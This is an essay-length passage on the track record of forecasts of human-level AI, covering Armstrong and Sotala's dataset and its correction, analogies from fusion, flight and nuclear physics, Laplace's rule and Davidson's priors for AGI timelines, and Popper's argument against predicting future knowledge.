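|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
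| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005–06 | Human-level machines, then singularity | 2029, then about 2045 | Open |

Many of their colleagues were less hopeful. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Unless human-level AI has already arrived, the last group was right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually read, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and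 whether he would live that long.

AI researchers did not promise human-level machines decade after decade. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection of forecasts he examined included only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

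An outsider would still have had trouble knowing whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field of AI, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it turned out to be wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no standing in AI, yet Muehlhauser found that the criticisms of the field's methods in Dreyfus's 1965 report were largely correct.

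### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace anecdotes like these with data from 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave a year with that probability.

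Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. Many predictions placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 from experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, so Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed also looked much like the rest, which led the two researchers to suspect that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes.

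Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column for expertise, but one column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", and 33 were not. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread this column.

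So the "experts" were a mixture of specialists who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on specialists, while the "non-experts" included specialists who gave reasons. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Grace considered about ten of the 95 entries obviously dubious. She thought the labels still matched real expertise fairly well, but not well enough to support the finding.

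Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are his, and the last comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which used an edited version of the same data.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
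| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups clearly differ. AGI researchers expected AGI much sooner than other AI researchers, who expected it sooner than outsiders. One possible reason is that AGI researchers knew more. Another is that people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. This selection effect would make AGI researchers too optimistic on average even if everyone's first guess had been unbiased.

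The correction doesn't show that experts predict well. Human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody could compare the predictions with the true date, and two groups can give similar answers when both are right or when both are wrong. The predictions are still widely scattered after the correction, so most of these forecasters must have been wrong by decades whatever the true date is. The correction also doesn't affect the argument that experts in any field tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI faced a single event that none of them had seen, and they got no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that people should be much less certain of any date for AI still holds.

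AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in their comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all the 1980 predictions have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are then 10-year predictions, though these make up only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions therefore lean towards short waits even when people's way of predicting hasn't changed. If the failures in the real data have a similar mix of waits to the whole set, recent forecasters must have been predicting somewhat differently from earlier ones.

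The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. The researchers who assembled the original sample worked for an institute with ties to those futurists, and they might have found quite different predictions if they had moved among machine-learning researchers.

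### "Always twenty years away"

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. AI Impacts found in the edited data that the predicted wait did stay roughly the same over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar distributions.

All six public predictions made before 1980 gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the median in Michie's survey was about fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. So the field as a whole was not unusually optimistic in the 1960s, though its most quotable people were. Even in Armstrong's re-analysis, where the cluster is easy to see, only 36% of all predictions gave a wait of 10 to 25 years.

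A forecaster who keeps predicting that AI is 20 years away is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose she gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. Her median wait is 20 years. If five years pass without AI and she learns nothing else, her median wait is still 20 years. Repeating the forecast would be a mistake only if she had ignored evidence from those five years that should have changed her estimate.

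By late 2026, the joke that AGI is always decades away fitted some forecasters better than others. The LEAP panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, about twenty-four years later, if it comes this century. The AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds of AI that dominates top experts before 2028.

According to a related saying, the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

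The Maes-Garreau law may hold for other technologies. The computer scientist Pattie Maes reportedly found the pattern among people who expected to upload their minds into computers, but nobody kept her data. Uploading would prevent their deaths more directly than human-level AI would. For human-level AI, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that many people expect to live to see it.

### Fusion, flight and the atom

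Fusion power is the usual example of a technology that has not arrived as forecast. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In December 2022, an American laser laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than the lasers had put into the fuel, but that is still far short of a working power station.

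Some of the delay in fusion is due to a lack of money. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency drew up several schedules for fusion, each with its own budget, but the government then spent less than the smallest of those budgets. Forecasts that depended on the larger budgets were therefore never properly tested. This doesn't excuse Bhabha's forecast, which he didn't make conditional on funding.

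People who think AI could arrive sooner than expected often cite Wilbur Wright, who reportedly said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew two years later. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wright himself recalled the forecast in a speech in Paris in November 1908, when he accepted a medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He added that the shock of being wrong had made him refrain from prediction ever since.

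That was a joke. In January of the same year, Wright had told his friend, the engineer Octave Chanute, that he still held to a prediction that nobody else would solve the problem of flight independently in less than five years. In the same letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he made fun of three rivals in France who had expected to surpass the Wrights within three months and had still not done so two years later. Wright's best-known forecast was too late, but he also noticed when other people's were too early. The 1901 remark is probably genuine, but the evidence for it is a story he told from memory seven years later to amuse an audience.

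The physicist Ernest Rutherford is famous for dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, nine years before the first nuclear chain reaction. As Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out, he was talking specifically about bombarding atoms with protons from an accelerator, which he correctly called "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he also limited the claim to the means and knowledge available at the time.

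These qualifications disappeared almost at once. Two days after the speech, New Zealand's *Evening Star* printed a cable, *Marsh of Science* (1933), which reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played the idea down because he feared a new weapon. That is hard to prove, but even without it, Rutherford's statement doesn't count as a failed forecast, because he gave neither a date nor a probability.

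In early 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent. Leo Szilard, who had been looking for such a reaction for years, recalls the exchange in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. German chemists had recently split uranium, and Szilard thought that the splitting atoms might release enough neutrons to split more atoms, which could be used to make a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep the idea secret. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and then gave the ten per cent figure. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

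Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in one afternoon on 3 March 1939. Fermi found them in a separate experiment, and in December 1942 he directed the first chain reaction.

Fermi's 10% estimate can't show that he was badly calibrated, though it is often cited as an expert's blunder. A forecaster who gives ten different things a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction was physically possible, not when one would be achieved, and he changed his mind once experiments showed that it was possible.

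Szilard's own record is a better warning, because he believed in the nuclear chain reaction more than anyone and still gave up on it just as it became practicable. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it because he could not make it work. Within weeks he heard about the splitting of uranium, which he hadn't foreseen, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

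### Studies that scored many forecasts at once

A few researchers have scored whole collections of forecasts instead of picking out memorable ones. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts judge the hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had happened by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had, a much higher share than in any other field.

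Two later studies also found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins found the same advantage for computers and robotics but could not explain it.

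Fye and her co-authors also tested the assumption behind the first premise directly, and found that forecasters who got the timing of an event wrong were as likely to have put it too late as too early. Forecasts over longer periods were less accurate. Quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, worked best for predicting when something would happen, while panels of experts were better at predicting whether it would happen.

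The record of failed forecasts is a reason to give wide ranges, especially when a date comes from experts' intuition, but not to give later dates. If a forecaster's median is ten years away, widening the range around that date raises the chance of an early arrival.

AI experts surveyed in 2016 about when various milestones would become feasible were not consistently too hopeful or too cautious. Levermore (2023) compared their answers with what had happened since and found that AI had moved faster than they expected in generating text and writing code, but slower in playing games and in robotics.

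Long-range speculation has a weaker record, though not a hopeless one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Fewer than half of each writer's predictions that the reviewers could judge had come true. Karnofsky titled his 2022 article on the review *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. That verdict is generous, but the writers were looking decades ahead, often at things that did not exist, and they were right far more often than random guesses would be.

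All these studies are limited by their samples, which consist mainly of particular devices and capabilities, many of them improvements on existing technology. Someone who can predict better satellite pictures cannot necessarily predict the year in which machines will take over research. A hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions are. Kahn and Wiener chose their hundred innovations because they thought them very likely, and the same hit rate on a list of long shots would have been much more impressive.

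### How famous errors mislead

Until a one-off event happens, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecaster. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive before then had failed. The same was true of predictions of powered flight until the Wrights flew on 17 December 1903.

If someone said in 2010 that human-level AI was a century away, nothing can prove her wrong until it arrives. Before that, the only errors that can be identified are dates that were too early. A long list of premature AI predictions therefore shows that people have expected AI too soon, but it can't show that this mistake is more common than expecting it too late.

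The written record may also underrepresent sceptics. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications gave no dates, and he thinks sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about the subject. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is eighty years away will probably write about something else, so databases of forecasts are more likely to include a colleague who expects it in twenty.

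The examples of overly pessimistic forecasts are just as selective. People rarely quote the many experts who correctly said that something was decades away. Wright's estimate of fifty years and Fermi's of ten per cent show that a leading researcher can be surprised by his own success within a few years, which matters if a government plans to wait for experts to agree. But these anecdotes don't show how often this happens, because people remember them for their unusual outcomes.

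### Choosing the reference class

Estimating a probability from this record requires choosing which past forecasts resemble the present one. Suppose the forecast is that AI will match human experts within five years. If the reference class is dated predictions of human-level AI, the success rate is zero, because all 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's data whose dates had passed had failed. If it is everything on Kahn and Wiener's list, the rate is a little under half. If it is only their predictions about computing and communications, the rate is about 80%. The forecast has something in common with all three classes, and a reader can't determine from the success rates alone which one to use.

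None of the three should be taken at face value. The zero was guaranteed in advance, and the 80% comes from forecasts far more modest than those of human-level AI. It is better to ask why the earlier forecasts failed and whether the same cause is still present.

Simon and Newell had very little evidence on which to base their forecasts. Simon told his audience in 1957 that examples of successful programs were "still very few". They worked with computers like the IBM 704, and a phone from 2015 is about three million times as fast. Perhaps their worst assumption was that a machine that mastered one skill would gain the others too. Some of the first AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, but when Deep Blue beat the world champion, it could do nothing except play chess. Forecasters in 2026 are better placed than the founders in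 that they can measure how quickly general-purpose systems improve across many tasks, and they find out within months whether a short-range prediction was right.

A sceptic can reply that forecasters have always found some way in which their own time was different. Forecasters in the 1990s also had data on trends in computer speed, and many argued that human-level AI would follow once machines matched the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala objected that such arguments are valid only if AI needs no new ideas, and that the people making them seldom showed this. The same objection applies to anyone who extends a trend in 2026. Better data make the trend easier to predict in the short term, but the forecaster must still show that it leads to human-level AI.

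Armstrong and Sotala used "grind" to mean progress that comes predictably from steady work and money, and contrasted it with insight. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. They said mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, but took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close. In 2012 that was a sensible use of a base rate, since people had been failing to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years. But those people had all worked without AI, so their failures would be the wrong reference class if AI became able to supply its own insights.

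## How much a missed deadline should lower the probability

By 2026, researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for seventy years without success. Those years, and the deadlines missed along the way, are evidence that it won't arrive soon, as sceptics argue, but they count mostly against estimates that were very optimistic to begin with.

### What a missed date is evidence of

Suppose a reader gives each of two views a 50% chance of being right. On the "near" view, transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and each of those years is equally likely. On the "far" view, the chance that it arrives is 1% a year.

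Suppose two views start out equally likely, one that transformative AI will arrive soon and the other that it will arrive later. The chance of five years passing without it is 50% under the first view and 95% under the second. If those five years pass without it, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 34% by Bayes' rule.

Yet the probability she gives to AI arriving in the next five years has risen from 27% at the start to 38%. If the near view is right, AI now has to arrive in the remaining five years, and this outweighs her loss of confidence in that view. She has to abandon the near view only if those years also pass without AI, and her probability for the following five years then drops to 5%. So a missed date can make the problem look harder and still raise the probability that the event happens in the next few years.

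A missed date may also discredit the forecaster, and the more confident she was, the more it should. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of transformative AI by a certain year, and another gave 20%. The first therefore gave a 10% chance that the year would pass without it, and the second gave 80%. If it does pass without it, a reader who had trusted them equally should now place 11% of that trust in the first forecaster. Had she said 30% instead of 90%, the figure would be 47%.

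Losing trust in a forecaster is different from concluding that AI is far away. A reader who decides that a forecaster knows nothing should go back to what she would have believed without his prediction. If ten people predict AI by 1980 and all of them are wrong, she learns something about ten forecasters, but all she learns about AI is that it hadn't arrived by 1980. She would have learned the same about AI if nobody had predicted anything.

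### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The same rule can estimate the chance of success after seventy years of failure. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

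For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the values of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail if the first n did, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(success in the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

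If we count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, n is 70 in 2026. The chance of success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%, in the next ten years and 5/76, or about 7%, in the next five.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument in 1993 that leads to nearly the same answer. If the present is a random moment in the whole wait for AI, it has a one-in-eight chance of falling in the last eighth. If 70 years have already passed, being in the last eighth means the whole wait is at most 80 years, so AI arrives within the next ten. The argument therefore gives a 12.5% chance that AI arrives within ten years.

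Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain the small gap between the two answers in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want to estimate the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half, which is also what Gott's formula gives. After seventy years without success, the length of the trials hardly matters. The chance of AI succeeding in the next ten years is 11% if we count in decades and 12.5% if we count in months.

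Gott applied his argument to many things, including Broadway plays. He held with 95% confidence that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times as long as it already has. In 2026, the rule gives the wait for AI between 1.8 and 2,730 more years. The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. His earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment*, applies the rule to Gott himself, who at 46 would have had a one-in-three chance of living past 139. The rule also gave the musical *Cats* between 100 days and 415 more years, and Caves pointed out that anyone could succeed with an interval that wide.

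Caves also showed that Gott's rule is equivalent to assuming that the yearly chance of an ending is one divided by the number of years so far. For AI, counting from 1956, that chance would be one in ten in 1966 and one in seventy in 2026. It would have fallen steadily while AI grew from a small academic field into a huge industry.

### Starting from a lower chance

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that its initial estimate is far too high. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower figures. After seventy years without success, the rule's estimate is still too high, although by less.

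Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on the history of technology. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the formula becomes

P(success in the next m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred 300, which gives a ten-year chance of 10/379, or about 2.6%, as of 2026.

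| First-year chance | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 2026, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure have removed most of the probability in the top row and almost none in the bottom one. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years can't say that the failures so far persuaded her, because on this model she would have said 1% in 1956 too. Davidson reached the same conclusion in 2021, arguing that an estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

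The result therefore depends on the choice of 1/300, and Davidson admitted that his evidence for it was weak. He listed eleven ambitious technologies and scientific advances that had taken researchers a median of 75 years to achieve. Because the list left out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. Other comparisons gave somewhat higher figures. Mathematicians had solved well-known open conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though he considered this the least relevant case. Counting only two past transformations on the scale of AGI gave an upper limit of about 1/130. He thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

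Someone who can't choose between starting values can spread her belief over several and adjust the weights as failures accumulate. Davidson tried this with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020 the weights had become 7%, 36% and 56%. In another version, he began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-year chance of 1/300 if it is possible. Sixty-four years of failure raised the chance that AGI is impossible only to 23%.

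### Which clock to count by

So far, we have weighted every year equally, although far more people worked on AI in 2025 than in 1960. Counting research effort or computation instead of years can change the answer severalfold.

If the next few years contain as much research as all the earlier years together, m equals n, and Laplace's rule gives m/(2m + 1), just under 50%. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year when Davidson wrote, and at that rate the total amount of research doubles in about seven years. Counting trials by research effort then gives a nearly 50% chance of success in the next seven years, while counting them by calendar years gives only 9%. Counting them by computation, if the amount used doubles every year, gives nearly 50% for the next year alone.

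A reader of Davidson's report made a similar point about Gott's argument in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Perhaps we should think of ourselves as random people interested in AI's arrival, rather than as living at a random moment. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling period.

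The record of failure shows that these figures of nearly 50% are too high. If research had grown by 11% a year since 1956, the total would have doubled about ten times. Laplace's rule would have given nearly even odds of success during each doubling, so the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Anyone who measures time by total research has to explain why this method did so badly before.

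Davidson also rejected treating every researcher's year of work as equally likely to succeed. If research grew exponentially, someone who assumed this would be as confident about the coming year after a thousand years of failure as she was early on. Instead, he counted each 1% increase in the total research so far as one trial. A field that grows at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would match his calendar estimate. AI research was growing faster than that, so his central estimate for AGI by 2036 doubled from 4% to 8%.

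For computation, he counted each 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to develop a single AI system. The table gives his 2020 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. In the last column, the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
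| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the clocks and assumed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

Spending on training runs has since grown faster than he assumed in his conservative case, in which the most expensive run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

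### What counting failures leaves out

The date from which to start counting years without transformative AI is partly arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule, the ten-year chance in 2026 is 27% if the count starts in 2000, 12% if it starts in 1956, and 2.6% if it starts in 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. It falls to 0.14% if the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. Davidson replied that ancient years should count for less because technology changed so slowly. When he weighted each year by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only about 220 modern years, which would make the ten-year chance 3.3%. The starting date matters much less if the first-year chance is low. If that chance is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 only raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 3.0%.

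A more basic objection is that the trials are not alike. One reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's model, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on later ones. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was practically impossible in 1957, no matter how lucky researchers were.

Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as a set of achievements, all required, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. Requiring two achievements instead of one raised his calendar estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because probability moved from the early decades to later ones.

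But that version assumes no knowledge of how many achievements are still missing. Suppose researchers know that three are missing, that each has resisted 64 years of effort, and that progress on one is no evidence about the others. Applying Laplace's rule to each one separately gives a 0.8% chance that all three arrive within sixteen years, compared with 20% if just one is missing. If a single advance, such as more computing power, would supply all three, the chance rises back towards 20%. A sceptic and an enthusiast who agree about every past failure can therefore give probabilities that differ 25-fold, because they disagree about what is left to do.

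Finally, the count ignores most of the evidence. Davidson describes his method as a guide for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and then heard only how much work and computation went into AI each year, and whether AGI had arrived. That person would not know whether machines could hold a conversation. Davidson's later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003. After 19 years without a collapse, Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing in the next year, which is far too high given what we know about modern buildings.

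When Davidson wrote, he thought the evidence he had left out made AGI in the next few years less likely, because the best systems were still far from it. If he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained. By late 2026 there was much more evidence that AGI would arrive soon. To raise a starting probability of 2.6% to 52%, that evidence would have to be forty times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it would be otherwise.

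### Crying wolf

Sceptics also cite the fable of the boy who cried wolf. They argue that people have warned about successive generations of AI and nothing terrible has happened, so the latest warning deserves no attention.

The villagers in the fable were right to stop listening to the boy. If he cries "wolf" just as often when there is no wolf as when there is one, his cry is not evidence of one. But they should then have gone back to assuming the ordinary chance of a wolf in those hills, which was above zero, since a wolf did eventually come.

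Scott Alexander gives a different reply in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, saying it may happen now "doesn't count as a failed prediction".

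Adding numbers to the story supports his argument. Suppose the doctor starts with a 10% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose up to 1,000 mg, and spreads the other 90% evenly over the possible lethal thresholds. The chance that the first 100 mg kills the patient is 9%. Once the patient has survived 500 mg, the chance that there is a lethal threshold below 1,000 mg has fallen only from 90% to 82%. The next dose covers all the remaining thresholds, so it has an 82% chance of killing him, which makes the fourth warning far more urgent than the first, despite three false alarms.

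The reply works for AI if the danger depends on capability and capability keeps rising, because the safety of a weaker system is then little evidence that a stronger one is safe. It also needs some independent reason to think that a dangerous threshold exists, such as doctors' knowledge that almost any drug is lethal in a large enough dose. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that the drug is harmless should raise it to 67% after the patient survives 500 mg, and should stop believing in a lethal threshold in that range if the patient survives 1,000 mg. Alexander's reasoning therefore can't justify holding on to a belief in danger indefinitely as safe steps accumulate.

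It also does not excuse a forecaster who said "probably" instead of "maybe". If the doctor had said each time that the dose would almost certainly be fatal, he would have been badly wrong three times, and the patient would have had good reason to stop trusting him.

Missed deadlines are hardest to excuse when one person keeps moving the same date. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within two years, and repeats the forecast every two years until he has missed five times. If 80% had been right each time, the chance of five misses would be about 1 in 3,000. If he had said 20% each time, and that had been right, the chance would be about one in three, so the misses would not be a good reason to distrust his forecasts.

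Forecasters can reasonably change their dates in response to new evidence. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed AI forecasts in 2024, noted that Kurzweil was still predicting human-level AI in 2029, as he had since 1999. He can be wrong about that date only once, but his consistency doesn't make it more likely to be right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date by which users gave AGI a 50% chance moved from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. A forecast is suspicious when its date moves later each time it comes near, while the forecaster stays just as confident and cites nothing new. Another prediction from such a forecaster is no evidence that AGI is near or far away, so it shouldn't change a reader's probability.

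## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

The second premise of the argument for discounting is that nobody can foresee future discoveries, so nobody can predict when an event that depends on them will happen. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this reasoning and used it against Marxism. More recently, admirers of the physicist David Deutsch have used it against forecasts of AI.

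### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws of history and to foretell its next stages from them. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from his preface. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
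3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing on its own, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the whole argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow resources. Malthus could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

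The first step is hard to deny, but it is also a prediction about history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought it extremely likely, on the evidence so far, that knowledge would continue to shape events. He was therefore relying on a trend, although he warned against mistaking trends for laws. That was reasonable, but AI forecasters can argue that they should be allowed to rely on trends too.

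The third step does not follow as it stands, because knowledge can strongly influence history without making every feature of it unpredictable. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre shared Popper's view of new ideas but still thought much of social life was predictable. Dallas Baptist University's outline of his best-known book, *After Virtue* (3rd edition), mentions scheduled activities, statistical regularities, and the ordinary workings of nature and society.

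Popper accepted part of this. He wrote that economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. His argument ruled out only predictions of events that new knowledge might influence. Progress in AI consists largely of new knowledge, so if the argument works for any forecasts, it should work for forecasts of AI.

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a critic disputes the second step. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now by definition, but that doesn't show that any such knowledge will exist. Likewise, a professor can't conclude that his students will get some exam questions wrong just because they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know. The critic is right about the logic, but would still bet that unexpected discoveries will influence history,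 which is enough to support scepticism about AI dates.

The same article mentions only in passing a more damaging objection, that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

### Why a machine cannot work out its own future answers

Popper admitted that his short argument for the second step was not a proof. He offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982), although Izolda Takacs traces the idea to his much earlier papers on indeterminism in physics. He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

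Suppose a computer has to predict today exactly what it will print at noon tomorrow. The printout depends on everything the computer does until then, including the work of making this prediction, so it has to work out its own calculations in advance. Unless it finds a shortcut, it will finish no earlier than noon, too late for the result to be a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

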